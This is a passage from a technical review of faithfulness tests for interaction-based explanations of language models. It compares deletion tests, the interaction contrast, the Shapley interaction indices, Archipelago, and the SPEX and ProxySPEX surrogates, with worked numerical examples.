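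Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) had already noticed that flattening loses information. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they used explanations that link a phrase in a question to a phrase in a passage that refers to the same thing. Two of their methods for training a model on these explanations required converting the links to a list of the tokens that appeared in any of them. The researchers called this conversion "lossy" and added a third method, which rewards the model for attending from each question phrase to its linked passage phrase.

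Sun and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they flatten interactive explanations. They suggest showing people the interactions and measuring which displays people prefer. That would test how plausible the pairs seem to people rather than how faithful they are to the model.

The test is still useful for comparing methods of selecting tokens. If deleting a set of tokens affects the prediction more than deleting random text of similar length, the predicted label depends more on that set than on typical text, whether the tokens were selected by single scores or as pairs. This may be enough for a reader who wants to know which parts of a document mattered. Testing whether the members of a pair interact requires the interaction contrast, which involves deleting each member separately.

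### Agreement with human-marked pairs

The framework also measures simulatability, complexity and agreement with human annotations. Of these, only agreement directly scores the pairing. To calculate it, Sun and colleagues first compared whole pairs with the pairs in SpanEx, then compared only the tokens they contain. The score for each comparison is average precision, which is high when human-marked items are near the top of the ranking.

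Span pairs scored higher than token pairs in all 12 comparisons and beat their random control in 11. Token pairs scored below their random control in three comparisons, all on FEVER. The best result was for BERT on SNLI, where attention-based span pairs scored 57.4%, compared with 33.8% for random span pairs.

When Sun and colleagues scored the same attention-based explanations only on their tokens, the gap nearly disappeared: the extracted pairs scored 78.3% and the random ones 77.0%. Most of the difference between these explanations and random text was therefore in how the tokens were paired, which the deletion test ignores. But these scores measure agreement with human annotations, which is again evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

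### Simulatability

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. In place of a person, Sun and colleagues trained a second model, the agent, to reproduce the original model's predictions from inputs with the explanations marked. They compared its F1 score with that of an agent trained without explanations. The marked text included the top span pair, or an equal number of tokens from the other explanation types.

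Span pairs improved F1 by up to 7.9 points, from 79.9% to 87.8% for BART on SNLI with Shapley values, but single tokens improved it by 8.3 points in the same setting. Span pairs gave the largest gain in 10 of the 12 comparisons according to the reported scores, although the count in the paper's text is 9. Some of the differences were very small.

The result also depends on how the agent receives the explanation. In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues put symbols around the selected text and gave both halves of a pair the same number, so the agent could see the pairing. When they instead added the selected text to the end of the input, span pairs came first in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but in only 2 of the 6 that used BERT. Neither version included a control with shuffled pairs, which could show whether the agent benefited from the pairing or only from seeing which words were important.

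The agents also received explanations at test time. Pruthi and colleagues deliberately avoided this by showing explanations to a student model only during training, then having it predict the original model's outputs without them. They did so because an explanation seen at test time could reveal the answer. For example, a useless explanation could highlight the first token for one label and the second token for another. The choice of token would reveal the label, even though the explanation contains only text from the input. Containing only input text is therefore not enough to make explanations safe, as Sun and colleagues argue theirs are. It is unknown whether the explanations in their experiment revealed the answer in this way.

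Later work illustrates both problems, unequal length and help at test time. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked a language model to predict another model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the other model's first answer. Explanations that named the most important sentence raised exact matches by 9.9–16.9 percentage points across three models, while those that named the most important token changed them by between −1.1 and 0.6 points.

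The sentence explanations were longer, however, averaging about 36 words compared with 10 for the token explanations. The prompts printed in the paper also give the predictor the questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence could supply facts needed for the second answer. Length and extra facts don't explain the whole gain, because for one model the top sentence added 16.9 points and a random sentence only 4.5. When Hong and Roth trained student models on the explanations and tested them without explanations, the gains from sentence and token explanations did not reliably carry over.

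### Complexity

The complexity measure is based on the idea that an explanation is easier to understand when a few items have most of the importance. Sun and colleagues convert the scores in an explanation to shares that sum to 1 and calculate their entropy:

complexity = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is each item's share. Three items with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have a complexity of 0.64, while three equal shares give 1.10, the maximum for three items. All three explanation types contribute the same number of items, because longer lists tend to have higher entropy.

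Token pairs had the highest complexity in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and in 8 they were more complex than randomly generated scores. Single tokens and span pairs were usually simpler and often similar in complexity. Sun and colleagues conclude that these two types may be easier to understand. The measure counts a pair of long phrases as one item, just like a single word, so it doesn't reflect how much text a person has to read. It also doesn't reflect whether the scores are correct, since an explanation that gave all the importance to one irrelevant token would have a complexity of zero.

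### The case for span pairs

Sun and colleagues conclude that span pairs perform best on most of the properties they tested, namely sufficiency, agreement with human annotations, simulatability and complexity. They argue that some applications don't need comprehensiveness because people prefer simple explanations with few causes. Their argument is reasonable for a reader who wants one adequate reason for a prediction, but less so for someone checking whether the model would have made the same prediction without a particular piece of evidence.

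The disagreement is partly about the right unit of explanation. Counting tokens penalizes every extra word in a phrase, while those who favor span pairs assume that these words help a reader understand the important ones. Sun and colleagues recommend combining the types to try to keep the coherence of span pairs and the comprehensiveness of single tokens.

Sun's 2026 thesis reprints the study without changing its scientific content or conclusions. In a new introduction, Sun is more cautious about deletion, describing comprehensiveness and sufficiency as "specific diagnostic tests" that researchers should consider alongside other properties. Sun warns that deletion can create unusual inputs, remove useful context, or test only one kind of dependence, and proposes that future work combine different kinds of highlights, use human feedback, and base explanations on signals from inside the model.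 The thesis doesn't add a deletion test that preserves the pairing.

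## Measuring how far a joint deletion departs from the sum of single ones

Deleting two spans together doesn't show whether they interact. The interaction contrast is based on the view that an interaction score is faithful only if it reflects the part of the joint effect that the effects of deleting each span alone don't explain.

### The interaction contrast

Let i and j be two spans, and let S be the other parts of the input that remain, which form the context. The value function f(S) is the number read off the model when only the parts in S are present. Adding i changes the output by f(S with i) − f(S) when j is absent, and by f(S with i and j) − f(S with j) when j is present. If the spans act independently, the two changes are equal. The interaction contrast is the change with j present minus the change with j absent:

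contrast = f(S with i and j) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S)

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes this quantity as the discrete equivalent of a second derivative. Swapping i and j leaves the formula unchanged, so i and j alter each other's effects by the same amount.

When S contains everything else in the input, the contrast takes four model runs. Suppose the probability of the original label is 0.90 on the full input, 0.50 without i, 0.60 without j and 0.40 without both. The contrast is 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.20. As before, this is the sum of the single drops (0.40 + 0.30) minus the joint drop (0.50). In the bridge example, the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when the answer requires both sentences (synergy) and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either is enough (redundancy).

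### Scores that include the single effects

Many scores for pairs skip the two single deletions. Group ablation, which Jumelet and Zuidema include in their comparison of interaction methods, is

group ablation = f(all) − f(all without i and j)

This is the comprehensiveness of the pair, so the deletion tests on span pairs described so far are versions of group ablation with different corrections for length. This score equals the sum of the two single drops minus the contrast. Two spans with large independent effects therefore get a high score even if they don't interact, and if the single drops stay the same, more synergy lowers the score.

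Comparing the joint drop with the larger of the single drops can't establish an interaction, because when two removals each do harm and their effects simply add, the joint drop is also larger than either single drop. *CUE-R* (2026) uses this comparison on 51 HotpotQA questions for which a search system had retrieved at least two chunks of supporting text. Removing one chunk lowered the answer's F1 score by 0.205 on average, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. In 19.6% of the questions, the joint removal did more harm than the worse single removal, which *CUE-R* interprets as non-additive interaction.

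| Score | Contributions add (0.5 each) | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint drop minus larger single drop | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | −1 | +1 |

*CUE-R* calls its measure "synergy", although it is zero when both parts are needed and highest when either one is enough. The reported averages give a mean contrast of 0.205 + 0.186 − 0.493 = −0.102, so on average the chunks were redundant. In 13.7% of questions, removing either chunk alone didn't change the answer, but removing both made it wrong. *CUE-R* calls this pattern complementary and suggests that the chunks were jointly necessary, but either one was enough for the model, even if a reader would have needed both.

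### Archipelago: detecting with the contrast, scoring without it

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use the contrast to find interactions but not to score them. Their method, Archipelago, has three steps:

1. Calculate the contrast for each pair twice, once with all other parts present and once with all of them replaced. Square both values and average them.
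2. Take the highest-scoring pairs and merge any that overlap. If "not" interacts with "very" and "very" with "bad", the three words form one group.
3. Score each group by keeping it alone: f(group only) − f(nothing).

Step 3 was changed because a contrast can have a confusing sign. Suppose a sentiment model scores a review −3 when it contains both "bad" and "awful", −2 when it contains only one of them, and 0 when it contains neither. The contrast is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +1. Tsang and colleagues object that a positive score poorly explains two words that both make the review more negative, and Archipelago gives the pair −3 instead.

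The sign is easier to interpret if the output is the score for the predicted label. If we measure negativity, the same outputs become 3, 2, 2 and 0, and the contrast is −1, negative as it usually is for redundancy. Archipelago's final score loses the information about interaction, because keeping only the pair produces a score of 1 in all three columns of the table above. It measures something closer to sufficiency, just as group ablation measures comprehensiveness. The squaring in step 1 also removes the sign, so the detector cannot distinguish redundancy from synergy.

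Tsang and colleagues tested the scores on a BERT sentiment classifier by correlating them with human sentiment ratings of phrases. For the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores, the correlation was 0.836 for Archipelago and 0.639 for group ablation. It was 0.286 for the Shapley–Taylor index and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index, both of which are built from contrasts. This is evidence of plausibility, and it compares scores that measure different things. A person who rates "bad, awful" as very negative is judging the whole phrase, not how much the second word adds to the first.

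### The contrast depends on the context

Archipelago calculates each contrast in two contexts because the results can differ, even in sign. Suppose a fact-checking model outputs 1 (accept) when at least two of three reports, A, B and C, support a claim, and 0 otherwise.

| Context | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | Contrast for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C absent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
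| C present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The model needs both A and B when C is absent, but either one is enough when C is present. Whether A and B interact positively or negatively therefore depends on the rest of the input.

A duplicate sentence can hide synergy in the same way. If an answer needs both A and B, their contrast is +1. Adding a copy of A makes the original unnecessary, so the contrast falls to 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. The model still needs the facts in both A and B, but a test on the marked sentences no longer detects this.

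Such copies are common in retrieved text. Yuan and colleagues examined 48 questions whose answers relied on a fact that also appeared on another page. For about half of them, standard search methods returned both the marked page and a page with a copy in the top five results. In a second benchmark, which supplies 15 candidate pieces of evidence per question, at least two candidates supported the same fact for 102 of 196 questions.

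### Averaging over contexts

Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, approached the problem through cooperative game theory, where players form coalitions and each coalition has a value. Comparing the value of two players together with the sum of their separate values was not enough, they argued, because the players may also join larger coalitions. They proposed averaging the contrast over every possible context. For an input with n parts and contexts T of size t, their Shapley interaction index for a pair is

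index(i, j) = Σ over T of [t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × contrast in T

The weights correspond to joining i and j into one unit, randomly shuffling that unit with the other parts, and calculating the contrast with the parts that come before it as context. This makes every context size equally likely.

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the Shapley–Taylor index. Its order-two version, which scores single parts and pairs, gives a pair

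index(i, j) = (2/n) × Σ over T of [contrast in T / C(n − 1, t)]

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. Here i and j are shuffled separately, and the context is whatever comes before both of them. Contexts with few other parts are therefore more likely.

In the example with three reports, the Shapley interaction index gives each context a weight of 1/2, so the score for A and B is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0. The Shapley–Taylor index gives a weight of 2/3 to the context without C and 1/3 to the context with it, because C comes before both A and B in a third of all orders. Its score for A and B is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

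The choice of weights matters more in longer inputs. The table shows the total weight given to contexts of each of three sizes when the input has ten parts, eight of them outside the pair. It includes the Banzhaf interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens also derived and which weights every individual context equally.

| Measure | None of the other eight present | Four present | All eight present |
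|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast on the full input | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Archipelago's detector (squared contrasts) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Shapley interaction index | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 20.0% | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.4% | 27.3% | 0.4% |

Deleting two sentences from a ten-sentence document measures their interaction with the other eight present. The Shapley–Taylor score averages over different subsets of those eight and gives the full set only about 2% of the weight. The two measurements may therefore disagree only because they describe different inputs.

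Archipelago's two contexts have the opposite weakness, because the method tests nothing in between. Tsang and colleagues assume that interactions requiring a mixture of present and replaced parts are unlikely. Their detector ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair on artificial functions of 40 inputs, but these functions were built to contain interactions that suit the two contexts. The two Shapley indices did no better than chance on the harder functions, one of which gave a higher output when 20 particular inputs were all present. Exact calculation would give every pair within that group a positive score and unrelated pairs zero. The failure probably came from estimating the indices from too few contexts, because a random context rarely contains the other 18 inputs in the group.

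### The axioms behind the two indices

Both indices satisfy three axioms. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of their scores. The dummy axiom means that a part that always adds the same amount has no interaction with anything. Symmetry means that relabelling the parts doesn't change their scores. Grabisch and Roubens proved that any index for pairs that satisfies linearity and the dummy axiom is a weighted sum of contrasts, and that adding symmetry makes the weights depend only on the size of the context. The three axioms don't determine the values of these weights.

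Grabisch and Roubens settled them with a recursive axiom, which sets the interaction of i and j equal to the value of i when j is always present minus its value when j is always absent. As *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains, adding the requirement that single scores equal Shapley values leaves only the Shapley interaction index. In the three-report case, either A or C is enough when B is always present, and the model needs both when B is always absent. A and C each have a Shapley value of 1/2 in both cases, so the interaction of B with either one is 0.

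Dhamdhere and colleagues replaced the recursive axiom with two others. Efficiency requires the scores of all single parts and pairs to sum to f(all) − f(nothing), which is 1 here. The interaction distribution axiom keeps an interaction among several parts out of the scores of single parts. No report has any effect alone, so all three single scores are 0. The scores of the three pairs must therefore sum to 1, and by symmetry each is 1/3.

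The two scores differ because they divide a three-way effect differently. Each pair of reports adds 1 when the third is absent, so the three pairs would give a total of 3 for the full input. The actual output is 1, so the three-way effect is −2. The Shapley interaction index adds half of this effect to each pair's score, giving 1 − 1 = 0. The Shapley–Taylor index adds a third, giving 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

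Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the score of 0 counterintuitive, because a majority vote consists entirely of interaction. They also object that the older index inflates some effects. If an output includes a term c that appears only when all three parts are present, the older index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2, while theirs gives each pair c/3, for a total of c. For a product of n parts, the older index inflates the total by a factor of n/2.

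These are good reasons to prefer the Shapley–Taylor index for dividing up an output, but they don't make it a better description of a particular pair. The score of 1/3 looks like mild synergy between A and B, although the two are redundant in the document that contains all three reports. The score of 0 looks like no interaction, although A and B interact in every context. Reporting +1 without C and −1 with C avoids both mistakes. Archipelago's detector also finds the interaction, since the squared contrasts average 1, but squaring discards the sign.

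### Directional scores

Some relations between words seem one-sided. In the review that contains "worst" and "surprisingly awful", Masoomi and colleagues found that "surprisingly" had no influence when "worst" was present, but "worst" still had influence when "surprisingly" was present. Their score for i given j uses only contexts that contain j, so it can differ from the score for j given i.

The contrast is symmetric, so it cannot be the source of this difference. Suppose the model's output for negative sentiment is 0 with neither word, 1 with "worst", −0.4 with "surprisingly" and 1 with both. Adding "surprisingly" when "worst" is already present changes the output by 0, while adding "worst" when "surprisingly" is already present changes it by 1.4. The directional scores measure these effects, though with only two words the published scores are half of these values. The contrast measures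 how much each word's effect changes when the other is present. The effect of "surprisingly" goes from −0.4 to 0, and that of "worst" from 1 to 1.4, so the contrast is 0.4 in both directions.

Scoring one feature given another is useful for deciding what can be removed. Masoomi and colleagues call feature i directionally redundant with respect to feature j if i's score given j is zero, and call the two mutually redundant if each scores zero given the other, as with "worst" and "awful". But a zero doesn't prove an interaction, because a word like "the", which never affects the output, also scores zero.

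In a masking test on film reviews, masking the directionally redundant words left post-hoc accuracy at 100%, while masking the words that made others redundant cut it to 54%. The comparison is badly unbalanced, because the first mask covered 3.5% of the words and the second 96.5%. The result on images of handwritten digits is more convincing. Masking the redundant 77.7% of the image regions left accuracy at 100%, and masking the other 22.3% cut it to 13.4%.

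*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) proposes directional scores that exclude the separate effects of inputs i and j. The method treats the attribution of i as the output to be explained and measures how much j contributes to it while i stays present. One example is the function x1 + x1·x2². If each input is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the output is 1 with x1 alone, 0 with x2 alone and 2 with both, so the contrast is 1. The method of Masoomi and colleagues gives x1 a score of 1 given x2, and x2 a score of 1/2 given x1. The difference between these scores comes entirely from the separate effect of x1.

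When Baniecki and colleagues apply their method to Shapley values, x1 and x2 each influence the other's attribution by 1/2. The two influences always add up to the Shapley–Taylor score for the pair. The same method applied to integrated gradients gives 1/3 in one direction and 2/3 in the other. This asymmetry reflects how the gradients behave between the replacement and the actual input, which deletion tests don't measure.

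### Removing one unit, then both

An experiment on AI agents shows how a joint deletion can check a set of scores. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agent skills, which are documents of rules, examples and scripts that an agent uses for tasks. Its method, SkillSV, scores each unit of a skill with a version of the Shapley value, based on the agent's success rate as units are added in different orders.

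Li and colleagues first built artificial skills with known interactions, including a redundant pair of units, where either was enough, and a complementary pair, where both were necessary. Removing one unit at a time gave the redundant pair a value of zero and counted the complementary pair's value twice. SkillSV recovered the intended values. They then took a pair of matching units from a real skill for editing spreadsheets. Removing either unit barely changed the agent's score, but removing both clearly lowered it.

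Each unit gets half the credit in both artificial pairs, so the unit values don't show which pair is redundant and which is complementary. Telling them apart requires removing one unit and then both.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the unit values sum to the total improvement from the skill's content. On four benchmarks, the sums were 0.95 to 1.04 times the measured improvement, whereas the sums from single removals ranged from −10 to 4.43 times that improvement. However, the gains along any one order of adding units always sum to the total improvement, even if they are divided badly among the units, so this check mainly tests the sampling and the shortcuts used to save runs. The single-removal sums were also very noisy, and for two of the benchmarks their 95% intervals included the measured improvement.

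Two of the study's precautions apply to text in general. Removing a unit also shortens the prompt, so Li and colleagues compared deletion with replacement by neutral padding of the same length on one benchmark. They also never removed a unit while keeping another that referred to it, since an agent might fail simply because the document was broken. Whether to follow that rule for ordinary text depends on what the test is meant to measure. Deleting a person's name can leave "he" without a referent, but a test of two sentences may be meant to detect the link between the name and the pronoun.

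### A protocol for two spans

A test of whether two spans interact could combine these precautions as follows:

1. Fix the spans, the output and the replacement for removed text in advance. Keep the question or claim in every run. Search the input for copies of what each span states, and either delete the copies with the span or report results with and without them.
2. Run the model on the full input, without i, without j and without both. Report the two single drops and the joint drop as well as the contrast.
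3. Repeat the four runs with the rest of the input removed, keeping both spans, only i, only j or neither. If the sign changes, report both results instead of an average.
4. Calculate the same contrasts for control pairs, and count how many are at least as large in absolute value as the one under test.

The choice of controls determines what step 4 can show. If a random span has no effect, its contrast with i is zero by arithmetic, so random pairs only measure how much the output fluctuates when text is deleted. More demanding controls would pair spans that have no apparent relation to each other but match the tested spans in length and in the size of their single drops. Matching the drops matters because two influential spans can produce a contrast simply because a probability cannot exceed 1.

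Control pairs should also be as far apart as the spans being tested. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) measured Shapley–Taylor scores between pairs of tokens in GPT-2 and BERT. The average score fell steadily as the tokens got further from each other and from the word being predicted. Two phrases in the same sentence would therefore tend to score higher than a control pair from different paragraphs, even if they had no special connection.

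If the model samples its answers, each condition needs repeated runs. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) did this for single deletions. It ran 64 questions three times with the full context and three times without the passage linked to the answer. For 59 of them, it also ran a sham deletion, which removed the passage closest in length to the linked one that didn't contain the answer. Accuracy fell by 77.6 percentage points without the linked passage, and was 81.4 points higher after the sham deletion than after the real one. The size of the effect isn't typical, because the researchers had selected questions for which the passage mattered in earlier runs. However, the sham deletion rules out shorter input as the explanation.

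Three repetitions are too few to measure a contrast on a single question. The contrast combines four noisy averages, while a single drop combines two, so it needs about twice as many repetitions for the same precision. In the worst case, the model answers correctly half the time in every condition, and the standard error with r independent repetitions per condition is 1/√r, which is 0.58 for three repetitions and 0.10 for a hundred. Using the probability of a fixed answer avoids sampling noise, and averaging over many questions reduces it. The average should use the same questions in all four conditions. Li and colleagues found that evaluating both sides of a comparison on the same tasks cut the variance to roughly a sixth in their smallest samples.

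When the output is deterministic, testing one pair in one context takes four runs. Twenty control pairs add three runs each, because all pairs share the run on the full input, which brings the total to 64. Covering both contexts takes 128 runs, and repeating that three times takes 384. Testing agents takes far more compute, because every run is a whole task. Li and colleagues calculate that a full evaluation of a 50-unit skill on 40 tasks, using ten orders and both deletion and padding, would need 40,800 runs. Their shortcuts reduce this to about 1,900.

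Searching for interacting pairs takes more model runs than testing a pair chosen in advance. Archipelago's two contexts require p² + p + 2 runs for p parts, or 112 for ten sentences and 422 for twenty. Calculating either Shapley index exactly requires a run on every subset of the input, or 1,024 runs for ten sentences and over a million for twenty. A pair found by such a search also needs a stricter comparison. Ten sentences form 45 pairs, and the largest of 45 contrasts can be sizeable even if no pair has any special connection, so it should be compared with the largest contrast from an equally wide search among unrelated sentences.

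## Testing whether interaction scores predict the output under many deletions

The interaction contrast tests one pair of spans at a time, in a context the tester chooses. Another way to assess faithfulness is to test all the scores in an explanation together. If the scores describe how the output depends on the parts of an input, they should predict the output after any deletion, including untried ones. The prediction is the sum of the scores of the remaining parts and groups. The explanation then serves as a surrogate, a simple function f̂(S) that approximates the value function f(S).

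A mask is a choice of which parts to keep. To test a surrogate, researchers draw random masks that they didn't use to fit it, run the model on each one and calculate

R² = 1 − Σ [f(S) − f̂(S)]² / Σ [f(S) − mean of f]²

An R² of 1 means every prediction is exact. A surrogate that always predicts the average output gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score.

### Interaction scores as a regression

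*Faith-Shap* defines interaction scores as the ones that predict best. It chooses a constant, a score for each part and a score for each group of up to a chosen size, so as to minimise

Σ over S of μ(S) × [f(S) − the constant − the scores of all parts and groups contained in S]²

Here μ(S) is a weight that sets how much each mask counts. With single parts only, one set of weights makes the scores equal to Shapley values. *Faith-Shap* keeps those weights when it adds groups. For an input with n parts, of which the mask keeps s, the weight is proportional to

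(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

The full and empty inputs get infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. The paper proves that no other weights produce scores that satisfy linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency together. Giving every mask equal weight produces different scores, called Faith-Banzhaf.

The weights determine which deletions the scores describe best. In a document of ten sentences, masks that remove exactly one sentence get about 20% of the finite weight under Faith-Shap and 1% under Faith-Banzhaf.

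An example in the paper shows why prediction might be a better criterion than the axioms behind the Shapley–Taylor index. Eleven people can work on a task. One person alone produces nothing, while a larger team produces 1 unit per person minus 0.1 for each pair. Faith-Shap gives each person a score of 0.95 and each pair −0.091. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, as if people worked better together. A team of six produces 4.5 units, compared with predictions of 4.3 from the Faith-Shap scores and 1.5 from the Shapley–Taylor scores.

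However, interaction scores can predict the output well and still describe a pair poorly. For the earlier model that needs two of three reports, both Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf give every pair of reports a score of 0, because the contrasts of +1 and −1 cancel. The Faith-Banzhaf surrogate is therefore additive, yet it has an R² of 0.75 on a model in which no report has any effect alone.

The regression also needs a list of every group of words that might matter. Scoring every word and pair in a 15-word text means fitting 121 numbers, including the constant. A 100-word text has about 79 million groups of up to five words, and a 1,000-word text has about 166 million groups of three. Penalising nonzero scores, as LASSO does, reduces the number of model runs needed to fit the regression, but the computer must still list every candidate group.

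### SPEX: finding the important groups without listing them

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid the list by assuming that only a few groups matter and designing the masks to reveal which ones. They write the value function in Fourier form, as a sum with one term for every possible group T:

f(S) = Σ over T of F(T) × (+1 if S contains an even number of T's members, −1 if odd)

The coefficients F(T) for two sentences, A and B, are as follows in the three cases from the bridge example:

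| Case | Constant | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Both needed | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |

The single coefficients are the same in all three rows, and the pair coefficient is a quarter of the interaction contrast. In longer inputs, the pair coefficient is a quarter of the Banzhaf interaction index, which is the contrast averaged over all contexts with equal weight.

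SPEX searches for the large coefficients in three steps:

1. **Sort the groups into buckets.** SPEX gives every part a random 8-bit label. For each of the 256 possible 8-bit strings, it builds a mask that keeps a part if its label and the string have an odd number of 1s in common. Transforming the 256 outputs gives 256 sums. Each sum adds up the coefficients of all groups whose labels combine (by exclusive or) to the same value. If few coefficients are large, many of these buckets will contain only one.
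2. **Identify the group in each bucket.** SPEX repeats the 256 runs after switching a chosen set of parts from kept to removed and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched parts, so the pattern of signs over several repetitions identifies the group. Switching one part at a time would take n repetitions. SPEX instead takes the sets from a BCH code, a type of code that corrects errors in transmitted messages, and needs only about 5 × log₂(n).
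3. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX subtracts each coefficient it has found from the buckets that contain it, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bucket. It uses three independent sets of labels, so two groups that share a bucket under one set will probably be separate under another.

With these settings, the code can identify groups of up to five parts. An input of 100 parts takes 31,488 model runs and one of 1,000 parts takes 43,008, so the number of runs grows slowly with input length.

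SPEX depends on sparsity, meaning that most coefficients are close to zero, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when the output isn't sparse. For film reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, the fitted surrogates had only about 82 nonzero coefficients on average. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that only a small fraction of the interactions it measured in language models were large. But a short list from SPEX is weak evidence of sparsity by itself, because the method only returns coefficients that stand out. The surrogates for those long reviews had an R² of 0.71, and the remaining 29% of the variance could be spread over many small interactions.

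### ProxySPEX: boosted trees

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation is too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using a second pattern, called hierarchy. When a large group has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too.

They measured hierarchy by taking the groups with the k largest coefficients and removing one member at a time from each. Each group's score is the share of the resulting subsets that are also among the k, and these scores are averaged. Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the constant, A, B and the pair A–C. Removing one member from the pair leaves A or C, and only A is on the list, so the pair scores 1/2. The other three score 1, so the average is 7/8. On 20 samples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, this average was always above 80%.

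The samples came from surrogates that SPEX had already fitted to an R² above 0.9, and neither task involves answering questions from several documents. The hierarchy also comes partly from the Fourier form. In the table above, the "both needed" case has single coefficients as large as the pair coefficient, although neither sentence has any effect alone. Similarly, when an answer needs three sentences, all seven groups of those sentences have coefficients of 1/8 in absolute value. A hierarchical spectrum therefore doesn't show that the model builds its answer from smaller combinations.

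ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. The procedure is:

1. Draw random masks that keep each part with probability 1/2, and run the language model on each.
2. Fit the trees to predict the output from which parts are present.
3. Convert the trees to Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the accuracy of the fit on the two tasks that the researchers checked.
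4. Optionally, re-estimate those coefficients by regression on the same runs.

The conversion in step 3 is exact and works upwards from the leaves. At each split on a part, the average of the two branches' coefficients for a group becomes that group's new coefficient, and half of their difference (absent minus present) is added to the coefficient of the group with the part included. For example, one tree splits on A, then on B if A is present, and outputs 1 only if both are present. The inner split on B gives a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for B. Combining this with the "A absent" branch, which is 0, gives 1/4 for the constant, −1/4 for A, −1/4 for B and +1/4 for the pair. These are the same values as in the "both needed" row.

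Trees suit hierarchical functions because they are built one split at a time. In this example, splitting on A alone already improves the prediction, after which the tree can split on B. If the output depended only on whether the number of sentences present was odd or even, no single split would help, so there would be no basis for choosing one. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness when boosted trees performed poorly on an artificial function that contained ten groups of five parts but none of the groups' subsets.

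### How well the surrogates predict

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 100 HotpotQA questions and 100 questions from DROP, a reading test that requires operations such as counting and sorting. The parts were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two datasets. For reviews, the output was the positive-class score of DistilBERT, a small text classifier. For questions, it was based on the probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct assigned to its own original answer. They replaced each removed part with an "unknown word" token and tested SPEX on 10,000 random masks per input.

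The table shows the average R² for selected input lengths. The additive column uses Banzhaf values, which come from a regression on single parts under uniform masks. The pairs column uses Faith-Banzhaf with groups of up to two parts.

| Dataset | Input length | Additive | With all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
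| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | Not feasible | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | Not feasible | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | Not feasible | 0.63 |

SPEX beat the additive scores in every range of input lengths on all three datasets, by 0.04 to 0.49. Where listing the groups of tokens was feasible, Faith-Banzhaf did about as well as SPEX, and sometimes slightly better. The main advantage of SPEX is therefore that it still works on long inputs.

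The rows for the shortest inputs show how well each type of surrogate can represent the output, but not how well it predicts the output under new masks. An input of 14 parts has 16,384 possible masks, and SPEX makes 21,504 runs at that length, so most of the test masks had probably also been used for fitting. Even with so many runs, an additive function captured only 38% of the variance on short HotpotQA inputs.

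Shapley values did much worse than the other additive scores, with an average R² of −17 on the longest reviews. Kang and colleagues explain that Shapley values are designed to sum to the output on the full input, not to predict the output on random masks. But *Faith-Shap* derives the same values as the best additive predictor under its own weighting of the masks. The result therefore shows a mismatch between the weights used for fitting and testing, and the fair additive comparison is with Banzhaf values or a LASSO regression on the same masks.

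Butler and colleagues made that comparison with far fewer runs, between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n). For n = 100 sentences, the upper limit is about 5,300 runs. They used reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images. The paper's main text and appendix name different Llama models for the two question-answering datasets. On average, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15–25% higher than LASSO's. SPEX matched LASSO only with the larger numbers of runs.

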